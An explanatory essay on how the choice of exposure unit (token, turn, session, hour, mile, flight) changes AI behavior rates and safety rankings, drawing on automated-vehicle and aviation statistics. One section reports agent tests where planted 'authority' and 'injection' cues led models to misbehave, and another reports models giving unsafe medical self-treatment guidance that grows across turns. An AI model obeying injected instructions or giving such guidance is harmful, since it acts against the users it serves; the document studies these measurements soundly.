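# Choosing the exposure unit for AI behavior rate claims

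## What a rate counts and what it divides by

A behavior rate describes how often an AI system does a particular thing, usually something its makers don't want it to do. The rate is a count of events divided by exposure. An event is one occurrence of the behavior, as a stated rule or a grader defines it, such as a crash, an invented citation or a deleted file. Exposure is the total amount of use during which an event could have occurred. For automated vehicles, the familiar unit of exposure is the mile. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have no customary unit. Their exposure can be measured in pieces of text, responses, conversations, hours or users, so two people who agree on every event but use different units can still disagree about which of two products misbehaves more.

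### Counts without exposure

Suppose reported AI harms double in a year. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists four possible reasons: systems fail more often, people report more of the failures, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled. The count alone doesn't distinguish between them. The rate is unchanged if use also doubled and has halved if use quadrupled, though a chart of incidents would show the same steep rise in both cases.

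Even a long series of incidents may not show the trend on its own. Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, using automated vehicles because California requires companies to file reports that can serve as a check. They inferred the phase that incidents had reached (rare, spreading and so on) from a public database of AI incidents alone, then compared their results with the California filings. Agreement was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

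The numerator of a rate also depends on what one counts. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two entries for 2024 covered two events, but the twelve for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025, because some were composite reports about many people. The same search therefore gives a sixfold rise in entries and at least a five-thousandfold rise in events.

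The grader's definition of failure matters just as much. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scored models under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in 6.10% of its responses. Gemma wrote almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of its responses. Each broader definition raises the two models' rates by different amounts, even when the exposure unit stays the same.

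### At-risk exposure

In some uses of an AI system, the event being counted cannot happen. Epidemiologists have a rule for such cases, which they apply to time. *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects* (Rothman, 2002) says that the denominator should include every moment at which a person could have had an event that would count, and only those moments. Someone who dies of leukemia stops adding time at death, while someone who recovers from a cold keeps adding time because they could catch another. For an AI system, the at-risk exposure is only the exposure in which the event was possible. If the event is obeying a malicious instruction in a file, for example, the at-risk exposure excludes use in which the model never opens that file.

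The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of agents, which are language models that work through a task step by step. The researchers planted cues that might draw an agent into one of several kinds of misbehavior, and recorded whether the agent ever read the cue. For the kind labeled "authority", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 terra misbehaved in 41% of all runs (a run is one attempt at one task) and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B in 34%. But GPT-5.6 terra read the cue in 95% of its runs, and Qwen3 235B in only 55%. Among runs in which the agent read the cue, Qwen3 235B had the higher rate, 56% against 43%. For cues labeled "injection", GPT-5.6 terra had the higher rate across all runs, 19% against 13%, but the two models were nearly equal among runs in which the agent read the cue, at 30% for GPT-5.6 terra and 31% for Qwen3 235B.

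The right rate depends on its use. A company that wants to know how often trouble will occur in tasks like these needs the rate over all runs, since missing the cue is part of how the model behaves. The at-risk rate is better for predicting what would happen if the model became more thorough and read more of the material available to it. The at-risk group also leaves out some flagged runs. Pooled over all models, graders flagged the "authority" behavior in 47.6% of runs in which the agent read the cue and in 7.1% of runs in which the cue never reached it.

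### Units for a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. The token is the smallest exposure unit in common use, and larger units group tokens in ways that depend on the product.

| Exposure unit | What it counts | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One piece of text that the model reads or writes in one step | The company that runs the model; paying programmers, for their own use |
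| Turn | One response by the model, together with the message it answers | The company; users, for their own conversations |
| Conversation (for a coding agent, a session) | A continuous series of turns between a user and a model | The company, once it has a rule for when a conversation ends |
| Run | One attempt by an agent at one task, from start to stop | Whoever launches the runs, such as a testing laboratory |
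| Agent-hour | One hour of clock time during which one agent is working | Whoever holds time-stamped logs of the agent |
| User-week | One user who was active at least once in a given week | The company, from its accounts; outsiders only if it publishes the number |

None of these units measures exposure as consistently as a mile does. A token count may include both the text the model reads and the text it writes, or only the text it writes, and an agent that rereads its own history at every step reads far more than it writes. A chat that someone reopens after three days counts as one conversation or two, depending on the company's rule. A user-week counts a person who asked one question the same as a person who typed all week.

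Access to exposure data is also uneven. Mengesha and colleagues observe that the public rarely knows how many people use a system, how many decisions it automates or how many conversations take place, so outsiders mostly have to estimate exposure from partial sources. An independent tester knows exactly how many runs and turns a test had, but not how many a typical user goes through in a week. Published rates therefore often use whatever unit the publisher had, and a reader who wants a different unit has to convert.

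### Two products, several rankings

An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator can matter. A chat assistant has 1 million conversations in some period. Each lasts 6 minutes and has 5 turns of 300 tokens, and graders find 500 events. A coding agent has 20,000 sessions in the same period. Each lasts 1 hour and has 100 turns of 400 tokens, and graders find 100 events. Assume for now that no conversation or session contains more than one event.

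| Exposure unit | Chat assistant: exposure | Chat assistant: rate | Coding agent: exposure | Coding agent: rate | The agent looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation or session | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 20,000 | 0.5% | ten times worse |
| Turn | 5 million | 1 per 10,000 | 2 million | 0.5 per 10,000 | twice as good |
| Token | 1.5 billion | 0.33 per million | 800 million | 0.125 per million | about 2.7 times as good |
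| Hour | 100,000 | 5 per 1,000 | 20,000 | 5 per 1,000 | the same |

All four rows describe the same 600 events. The products' rates differ only because their sessions differ in length and their hours differ in the number of turns and tokens. An agent session lasts ten times as long as a chat, so an equal rate per hour becomes a tenfold gap per session. The agent gets through 100 turns and 40,000 tokens an hour, against 50 turns and 15,000 tokens for the chat assistant, so the same five events per 1,000 hours give the agent a lower rate per turn and per token.

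The rate per conversation equals the rate per turn multiplied by the number of turns in a conversation. Here the agent has half the rate per turn but twenty times as many turns, so its rate per conversation is ten times as high. The product with the higher rate per turn also has the higher rate per conversation only if its conversations are at least as long as the other product's, or if the rates per turn differ by a larger factor than the conversation lengths do. Chat assistants and coding agents differ a lot in conversation length.

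Which row to use depends on the reader's purpose. The first row is for someone about to start one conversation or session who wants to know how likely it is to go wrong, though the session will probably do much more work than the chat. The rate per turn suits a reviewer who checks responses one at a time, and who will find on average one event in every 10,000 chat responses or 20,000 agent responses. The rate per token suits someone paying for a monitor that reads everything. They would pay for 3 million tokens of reading per event found in the chats and 8 million in the agent's sessions. The hourly rate is for a team on call, which should expect five events in 1,000 hours of running either product.

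Even when the clock hours are equal, the machine does different amounts of work in them. Much of a six-minute chat is a person reading and typing, while an agent may be working for nearly all of its hour.

The example does not include the number of users, so it gives no rate per user-week. If the million conversations came from 200,000 user-weeks and the 20,000 sessions from 2,000, the rates would be 0.25% and 5%, and the agent would look twenty times worse than the chat assistant. For someone responsible for all the harm a product does, the totals of 500 and 100 may matter more than any rate, and by that measure the chat assistant is five times worse.

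### From a rate to a chance

People often want to turn a rate for a small unit into a chance over a longer stretch of use. If an event has chance *p* in each unit, and the units are independent, the chance that *n* units pass without an event is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the coding agent, *p* is 0.00005 per turn and a session has 100 turns, so the formula gives a 0.499% chance of at least one event in a session. Simple multiplication gives nearly the same figure, 0.5%, but the two methods diverge over longer stretches. For a programmer who runs 1,000 sessions, each with a 0.5% chance of an event, multiplication gives 5, which is the expected number of events but cannot be a probability. The formula gives a 99.3% chance of at least one event.

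Time has no natural smallest piece, so for hours the calculation runs slightly differently. The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance of an event per small unit of time, given that none has yet occurred. Cut a period *t* into a great many slices, apply the formula above to the slices, and let them shrink. If λ is constant, the chance of at least one event approaches

1 − exp(−λ*t*)

Both invented products have a λ of 0.005 per hour. Over 40 hours of use, the chance of at least one event is 18.1%, while multiplying the rate by the hours gives 20%. Rothman treats multiplication as good enough while the resulting risk stays below about 20%, and gives an example slightly above that limit, in which 1,000 people have a death rate of 11 per 1,000 person-years. Over 20 years, multiplication predicts 220 deaths, but the expected number is about 197 because each death leaves fewer people who can still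 die.

Rothman also gives the example of a newspaper reporting that 60-year-old women have a 2% risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. That figure would be absurdly high for the next week and much too low for a lifetime, so it has no meaning without a stated period. Similarly, "a 0.05% chance of misbehavior" has no meaning unless the claim specifies what the 0.05% is a percentage of.

Estimating the expected number of failures requires weaker assumptions than estimating the chance of at least one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* predicts the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the failure probability of a single response by the number of queries, and presents this as a first approximation that assumes independent responses. The expected total holds even without independence, provided the average failure probability in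 deployment matches the one in the test, which is a demanding condition. Independence is essential for calculating how likely at least one failure is, or how far the actual count may stray from the expected one.

### Clustering

Events in AI use are often clustered, meaning they are not independent and tend to occur in the same conversations or with the same users. A user who presses for something dangerous often presses again on the next turn, and a model that has complied once has its earlier answer in its context, which can make it more likely to comply again.

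*TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user declares a plan of medical self-treatment and then follows up. A judge labeled 26.4% of the responses unsafe on the first turn, 63.0% on the second and 53.1% on the third. If the turns were independent, about 87% of conversations would contain at least one unsafe response. The actual share was 71.6%, because the 5,697 unsafe responses fell in only 2,864 conversations, an average of about two in each. The rate per turn is still a correct average, but it can't be converted to a chance per conversation by assuming that turns are independent.

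The same figures are evidence against the assumption of a constant hazard, since the risk more than doubled from the first turn to the second. The risk also rises faster in some models than in others. One model gave unsafe guidance on the first turn less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of the conversations it began safely later turned unsafe, against 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. A per-turn rate from one-turn tests would rank these two models in the wrong order for people who have longer conversations.

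Clustering can also reduce the most alarming number in the invented example. If the coding agent's 100 events fall in 20 sessions, five in each, instead of one per session, there are still 0.5 events per 100 sessions, but only 0.1% of sessions contain an event. If the chat assistant's events still occur one per conversation, the agent is twice as bad by that measure instead of ten times as bad.

The same difficulty arises when a rate is measured per user. Suppose that 0.1% of a product's users have an event in any given week. If they are the same people every week, 0.1% of users are affected in a year. If every user instead has an independent 0.1% chance each week, about 5.1% are affected in a year (1 − 0.999^52). The weekly figure is compatible with both cases, and distinguishing them requires tracking accounts from week to week.

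Clustering also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that if scores on test questions sharing a reading passage were perfectly correlated, the whole group would count as a single observation. Most cases lie between independence and perfect correlation, and the standard correction is to divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation within clusters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that with clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal size. Correction has limits, though, because benchmarks often draw on only 2 to 10 sources, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual adjusted error margins are too small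 with so few clusters.

Kaur adds a case in which the reported rate counts prompts, although users receive responses. Anthropic reported in the model card for Claude 2, the document describing that model, that 4 of 328 test prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a usable rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, and the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

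### When the count is zero

The true rate can be above zero even when the count is zero. If each unit has probability *p* of producing an event, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent units is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, a count of zero would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for *n* above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. Kaur applies it to AI tests, where no harmful answers to 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174.

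Any problem with the unit is also a problem with the bound. If the coding agent had finished its 20,000 sessions without an event, the upper bound would be 0.015% per session, or 1.5 per million turns. Multiplying the per-turn bound by 100 turns per session gives 0.015% again, so the smaller unit adds no information, though its bound sounds far more impressive. It also requires assuming that the turns within a session are independent. If instead either every turn in a session has an event or none does, the per-turn bound is a hundred times too low. For the same reason, Kaur insists that an expert who tries a hundred prompts on a model, shaping each by the reply to the last, has run one trial. If no event occurs in that one trial, the upper bound on the rate is still very high.

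The upper bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that an upper bound chosen for prudence can backfire when someone uses it in a later prediction. For example, multiplying the 0.57% bound from 520 clean prompts by a million queries gives 5,700 harmful answers. The test found no harmful answers, a result compatible with 5,700 per million queries but also with 5. Judging which is more likely requires evidence beyond the 520 prompts.

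## Miles driven by automated vehicles

Road safety researchers have long used the mile, mostly because it is easy to count. Every car has an odometer, and nobody has to decide where one mile ends and the next begins. A car that goes twice as far also has roughly twice as many chances to hit something. Governments estimate the total miles driven, so researchers can divide the number of crashes in police records by that total. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) divides the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013 by nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, which gives 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Companies that build automated vehicles therefore had a human rate to compare their vehicles with from the start.

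### What Waymo counts

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles by the end of June 2026. These are miles driven without a human driver, including those with no rider in the car. Waymo publishes crash rates for these miles at several levels of severity, alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
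|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

A crash enters these counts only if something touched the Waymo car and the car was not in a parking space, because police records leave out vehicles that nothing touched and treat parked cars as fixed objects. An injury to anyone involved is enough, no matter who was at fault, and a crash that injures three people counts once.

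The human benchmark for injuries is adjusted upward because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The benchmark also averages over all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a fleet can beat it without being as safe as a careful driver.

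Looser definitions of a crash give much higher rates for the same miles. Companies must report even minor damage to the federal government, and in 41% of the collisions Waymo reported (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. An independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, used data from instrumented cars to estimate that human ride-hail drivers have 64.9 crashes per million miles. The national figure from police reports is about a twentieth of that, at 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Ride-hail drivers work in difficult traffic, which explains some of the gap, but much of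 it probably comes from small bumps that nobody reports.

### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Their calculation is the one behind the rule of three, with each mile as an independent unit. If *R* is the chance of getting through one mile without a death and *C* is the confidence level, the distance required is

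*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

With *C* at 95% and *R* at 1 minus 1.09 per 100 million, *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same formula gives much shorter distances for more common outcomes, with 3.9 million miles for injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and 1.6 million for reported crashes (190 per 100 million).

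Waymo's total is now almost 275 million miles, but the calculation applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately. It says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries.

The 275 million miles are also a minimum. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. That would take the same hundred cars 500 years. Measuring exposure in hours or trips wouldn't help much, because deaths are rare and the fleet would have to do just as much driving to observe enough of them.

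### Crashes, crashed vehicles and injured people

The numerator also needs a unit, and it has to match the denominator's. Waymo illustrates this with two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, even though each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Suppose a company's only automated car also drives 100 miles and collides with somebody else's car. The company records one crash per 100 miles, which looks twice as bad as the human rate of 0.5, although the automated car crashed as often as each human driver.

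The proper comparison counts crashed vehicles for both the automated fleet and the national benchmark. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses 190 crashes per 100 million miles, which counts each crash once regardless of how many vehicles were involved. Substituting the 2022 rate for crashed vehicles reduces the distance a fleet must drive without a crash from 1.6 million miles to about 0.9 million. With the mismatched units, a fleet would have to drive almost twice as far as necessary to pass the test.

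Counting injured people instead of crashes gives another rate. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more crashes with injuries. Loupia (2026) reported the figure in late September under the headline *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, which describes the 841 crashes as 841 injuries. The number of injured people could be larger, since one crash can injure several. Waymo can't calculate it from the federal crash reports, which give only the worst injury in each crash.

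Waymo also has a statistical reason not to count injured people. As a fleet grows, its cars collide with each other more often, and the number of people hurt in such a crash is divided by the miles of two fleet cars instead of one. Injuries per mile would fall even if each car crashed as often as before.

Miles per crash can obscure how much a system reduces crashes. Waymo quotes a checklist for safety studies that compares two automated systems, each with its own benchmark. One system travels 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and the other travels 500,000 against 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. Crashes per mile show this difference directly because the rate is proportional to the number of crashes.

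### Miles that are not alike

Dividing by miles removes the effect of distance only if crashes rise in proportion to distance. Among human drivers they don't. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, gives figures from a study of drivers aged 26 to 40, grouped by how far they drove:

| Average distance per year | Crashes per million km | Crashes per driver per year |
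|---|---|---|
| 1,272 km | 72.4 | 0.092 |
| 8,497 km | 14.7 | 0.125 |
| 25,536 km | 5.8 | 0.148 |

The people who drive least have more than twelve times as many crashes per kilometer as the people who drive most, but almost 40% fewer crashes per year. Elvik also fits a curve to four studies of this kind, and on that curve, driving twice as far goes with only about 25% more crashes.

Researchers call this low-mileage bias. Janke (1991), in *Accidents, mileage, and the exaggeration of risk*, attributes it largely to the roads people use. People who drive little do much of their driving on congested city streets, while people who drive a lot cover most of their distance on freeways, where driving is simpler and there are far fewer crashes per mile.

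Suppose every driver has 4 crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 per million on freeways. Ann drives 4,000 city miles and 1,000 freeway miles a year. Ben drives the same number of city miles but 6,000 freeway miles. Ann drives half as far as Ben but can expect 77% as many crashes, 0.017 a year compared with his 0.022. Her rate is 3.4 crashes per million miles and his is 2.2, so she looks about 55% more dangerous even though they are equally safe on either type of road.

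The bias greatly affects how dangerous older drivers appear. *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers* (Rolison and Moutari, 2017) found that American men aged 70 and over had 1.73 times the fatal crash risk per mile of men in their sixties. The ratio fell to 1.09 when the analysis also accounted for how often and how long people traveled.

The California DMV's *Teen and Senior Drivers* (2020) reports crash rates per licensed driver and per mile, along with a ratio that can be calculated without mileage data. The ratio is a group's share of at-fault drivers divided by its share of innocent drivers in crashes, who serve as a rough sample of the people on the road. A group with 12% of the at-fault drivers and 8% of the innocent ones would have a ratio of 1.5.

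The traffic researcher af Wåhlberg questions whether distance itself explains the curve. Drivers tend to drive more as they get older, af Wåhlberg argues, so the low-mileage groups may contain many inexperienced drivers who would crash more often at any distance. Limiting the sample to ages 26 to 40, as in the table above, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a 35-year-old who rarely drives may also have little experience.

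Differences in experience between drivers matter less for a robotaxi fleet, because a car with few miles runs the same software as the rest. But the mix of roads matters as much as it does for Ann and Ben. Waymo limits its comparison to surface streets because it has driven few freeway miles so far. If it added many freeway miles to the total, its overall rate would probably fall even if the cars drove no better on any street.

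Crash risk on surface streets also varies by city. The human benchmark for crashes with injuries is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco, more than three times the 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's combined benchmark of 3.77 is an average weighted by where its cars drive. If the fleet had driven 40 million of its San Francisco miles in Phoenix instead, the combined benchmark would have been about 3.07. Waymo also weights the human rates within each city toward the areas where its cars drive most, so the benchmark can change when the cars move to different neighborhoods. The San Francisco benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71 between Waymo's releases for March and June 2026. The comparison still covers only places where Waymo operates, none of which gets much snow.

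### Counting chances to crash

Elvik calls the vehicle-kilometer a black box because it contains no information about what happened along the way. A kilometer driven on an empty road counts the same as one in which the car meets a hundred others. Elvik would instead count situations that could turn into a crash, such as meeting an oncoming car, braking, changing lanes or taking a curve. This is close to measuring at-risk exposure directly. A Norwegian who drives 13,000 km a year encounters 78,000 such situations by a rough estimate, or six per kilometer.

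Measuring crashes per encounter instead of per vehicle can reverse a conclusion about traffic. On a two-way road without a barrier, the number of encounters between oncoming cars rises with the square of the traffic. If traffic grows from 1,000 to 10,000 vehicles a day, Elvik's formula gives 100 times as many encounters. A model that Elvik cites predicts that crashes between vehicles grow with traffic to the power of 1.1, or about 12.6-fold in this case. Crashes per vehicle therefore rise by 26%, but crashes per encounter fall by 87%. The rate per vehicle is more useful for choosing a route, because a driver on the busier road meets more oncoming cars. The rate per encounter is more useful for studying how well drivers handle oncoming traffic.

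Even when people agree to count situations, they can disagree about which ones. Elvik describes an example by Hauer, another road safety researcher, about crashes involving cars that turn left at traffic lights. The left-turn signal can come on before oncoming traffic gets its green light or later, while oncoming traffic still has it. The later signal has the lower crash rate per left-turning car. The two rates are equal if crashes are divided by the sum of left-turning and oncoming cars, and the earlier signal has the lower rate if they are divided by the product of the two flows. Elvik says it isn't obvious which denominator best reflects the opportunities for a crash, if any of them does.

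### Miles with nobody aboard

A robotaxi drives empty on its way to the next rider or to a charging station. Those miles count as at-risk exposure for injuries to pedestrians, since an empty car can hit someone as easily as a full one, but not for injuries to riders. Waymo acknowledges that empty miles account for part of its advantage in crashes with injuries. It argues that they can't account for most of it, because the counts include people outside the car, and because crashes with airbag deployments show a similar reduction and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

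Dividing by passenger-miles would change the rate again. Suppose 40% of a fleet's miles are empty and its cars carry an average of 1.5 riders over the rest. Every 100 vehicle-miles then produce 90 passenger-miles, and a rate of 0.67 crashes per million vehicle-miles becomes 0.74 per million passenger-miles. With 2.5 riders per occupied mile, it would be 0.45. A city that wants to know how robotaxis affect safety on its streets should use vehicle-miles, because its residents share the road with empty cars too. Passenger-miles are better for comparing ways to move people, though the comparison with a private car depends on whether its driver counts as a passenger.

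### Two sets of records that can't rank companies

California required companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, when the automated system stops driving and a human takes over. Dividing disengagements by miles gives a rate, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* why it isn't a sound basis for ranking companies. Companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and they differed in how they reported. The records also left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

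The numerator is a particular problem because a disengagement can be a person's decision. One company might tell its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and record 50 disengagements in 100,000 miles of city traffic. Another might test on quiet suburban roads, tell its drivers to intervene only to prevent a crash, and record five over the same distance. The second company's rate is ten times lower, but its system may be worse. Even when the mileage is accurate, the rate depends as much on the drivers' instructions and the routes as on the software.

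Federal records, by contrast, contain crashes but no exposure figure, so they can't be turned into rates. They come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles or advanced driver assistance. Lin and colleagues add that companies differ in how much they can learn about their own crashes, that early reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that several reports can describe the same crash. A company whose cars transmit detailed data may look worse simply because it learns of more of its crashes.

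Waymo's figures show how misleading a crash count can be. Multiplying its published rates by its miles gives about 157 crashes with injuries through March 2026 and about 182 through June, an increase of 16%. But its miles grew by 23%, so the rate fell from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles. Someone with only the federal reports would see more crashes but couldn't calculate the rate. Waymo publishes its mileage, and other researchers can use its files to repeat the calculation. They still depend on Waymo for the denominator, which is why Lin and colleagues ask for transparent methods and independent replication where possible.

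### Which conditions hold for language models

A company's servers can log tokens, turns and hours as routinely as an odometer logs miles. But different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and some write far more than others. A model that pads its answers lowers its rate of misbehavior per token without behaving any better. A taxi company could also lower its crash rate per mile by adding miles where crashes are unlikely, such as in an empty parking lot, but it would have to pay for the electricity and tires.

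The assumption that risk grows in proportion to exposure is only roughly true for miles and can be less accurate for turns, as the medical conversations in *TAF-MED* showed. As with city and freeway miles, analysts can calculate separate rates for early and late turns, or for different kinds of requests, and then weight them to match actual use. Waymo can do this for roads because it has data on where people drive and where they crash. Doing the same for a chatbot would require a breakdown of turns by subject and position in the conversation, which outsiders would need the company to provide.

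Language models have no equivalent of the human crash rate, because nobody has kept decades of records on how often human advisers give dangerous answers per thousand words. A rate per token or per turn is therefore mostly useful for comparing one model with another, or with its own earlier version. These comparisons have the same problem as the disengagement reports if the models serve different users. Lin and colleagues extend their argument to other deployed AI systems and propose an "evaluation contract" that would state the exposure and other assumptions behind a comparison.

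Severe crashes are also easier to find than harmful chatbot answers. They leave injured people, deployed airbags and police reports, and many of those records come from someone other than the company. A harmful answer may leave only a line of text on the company's own servers, and it is counted only if a user complains or a grader reads it. However, a popular chatbot can accumulate 275 million turns much faster than a fleet can drive 275 million miles, which takes years. Finding no harmful answers in those turns would mean little unless someone had checked them, so the denominator should include only the turns that graders examined, or a sample from which they can estimate the rest.

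## Flights, flight hours and demands on safety systems

Miles are a reasonably good exposure unit for cars because a car can crash anywhere along its route. Airliners mostly have accidents near the beginning or end of a trip, so aviation agencies usually count flights instead of miles or hours. Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems or test software have also had to choose between counting time and counting uses.

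### Why aviation counts departures

Final approach and landing take up about 5% of an average flight but accounted for 48% of fatal accidents from 2007 through 2016, according to Boeing figures in Thomas's *Landing The Most Dangerous Phase of Flight* (2018). Cruising takes up 57% of a 1.5-hour flight and accounted for 11%. Final approach and landing therefore had about 50 times as many fatal accidents per hour as cruising. Airbus' *Accidents by Flight Phase*, with data through 2025, also places most accidents of the last 20 years in takeoff, approach and landing.

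Every flight has one takeoff and one landing, however long it lasts. Suppose two airlines each have one accident per million flights, but one flies 1-hour routes and the other 10-hour routes. Per million flight hours, the short-haul airline has 1 accident and the long-haul airline has 0.1. The short-haul airline looks ten times worse, although a passenger has the same chance of being in an accident on either airline's flights. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a 1990s study of the data that American regulators could release, warns that rates per mile make commuter airlines look worse in the same way. It says most researchers prefer to divide by departures.

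Departures are still an approximation, because some accidents happen in cruise. Suppose Boeing's shares describe 1.5-hour flights with one fatal accident per million, and the risk in cruise grows in proportion to time. Flights of 1 hour would then have 0.94 accidents per million, and flights of 10 hours would have 2.1. Two equally careful airlines flying these lengths would differ by a factor of 2.2 per flight, with the long-haul airline looking worse, and by a factor of 4.5 per hour, with the short-haul airline looking worse. Departures therefore come closer than hours to giving the two airlines the same rate.

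Organizations that use the same unit can still publish different rates. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives 85 accidents for 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million. ICAO's total of about 38 million flights is nearly the same, so most of the gap comes from what each organization counts as an accident. Unless someone dies, IATA generally counts only major structural damage that destroys the aircraft or costs more to repair than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's "hull reserve value" (a type of insured value), whichever is lower. IATA hasn't raised the $1 million threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder damage now qualifies, and the accident rate looks worse than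 it would if the threshold had kept up with inflation.

IATA also reports 1.03 accidents per million flights for jets and 4.08 for turboprops, propeller planes that mostly fly short routes. If jet flights averaged 2.5 hours and turboprop flights 1 hour, the fourfold gap per flight would become a tenfold gap per hour.

### The traveler's question

A traveler may care less about the accident rate than about the chance of dying in an accident, and the two can move in opposite directions. ICAO's rate of fatal accidents fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures between 2024 and 2025, but the death rate rose from 65 to 78 per billion passengers because one crash killed 260 people.

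Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation safety at MIT, and Alexander Wang started from the traveler's question in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). If a passenger picks a nonstop flight at random, what is the chance of being killed on it? Their answer, the Q-statistic, is

*Q* = *V* / *N*

where *N* is the number of flights and *V* is the sum, over all flights, of the fraction of passengers killed. A crash that kills everyone adds 1 to *V*, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. Large American airlines flew 44.7 million domestic flights from 1987 through 1996 and had 15 accidents in which passengers died. These add up to only 6.63 full losses, so *Q* is about 1 in 6.5 million. Treating every fatal accident as a full loss would make it about 1 in 3 million.

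Barnett and Wang objected to hours because the rate could change when the average trip got longer or shorter, even if safety stayed the same. They also objected to dividing deaths by passengers. They argued that a plane hitting a mountain is no more evidence about an airline's safety with 150 people aboard than with 50. Suppose one flight in a million crashes and kills everyone aboard, and flights carry 130 people on average. The risk per boarding is 1 in 433,000 if the crashed plane carried 300 people and 1 in 2.6 million if it carried 50, but *Q* is 1 in a million in both cases.

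Barnett has since used deaths per boarding anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that he and Jan Reig Torra found one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings worldwide from 2018 to 2022, compared with one per 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. How full the crashed planes were probably affects the rate less over several years of worldwide traffic than in a comparison of airlines. The two measures also differ slightly, since *Q* is the risk of death on a random flight and deaths per boarding is the risk to a random passenger, who is more likely to be on a large, full plane.

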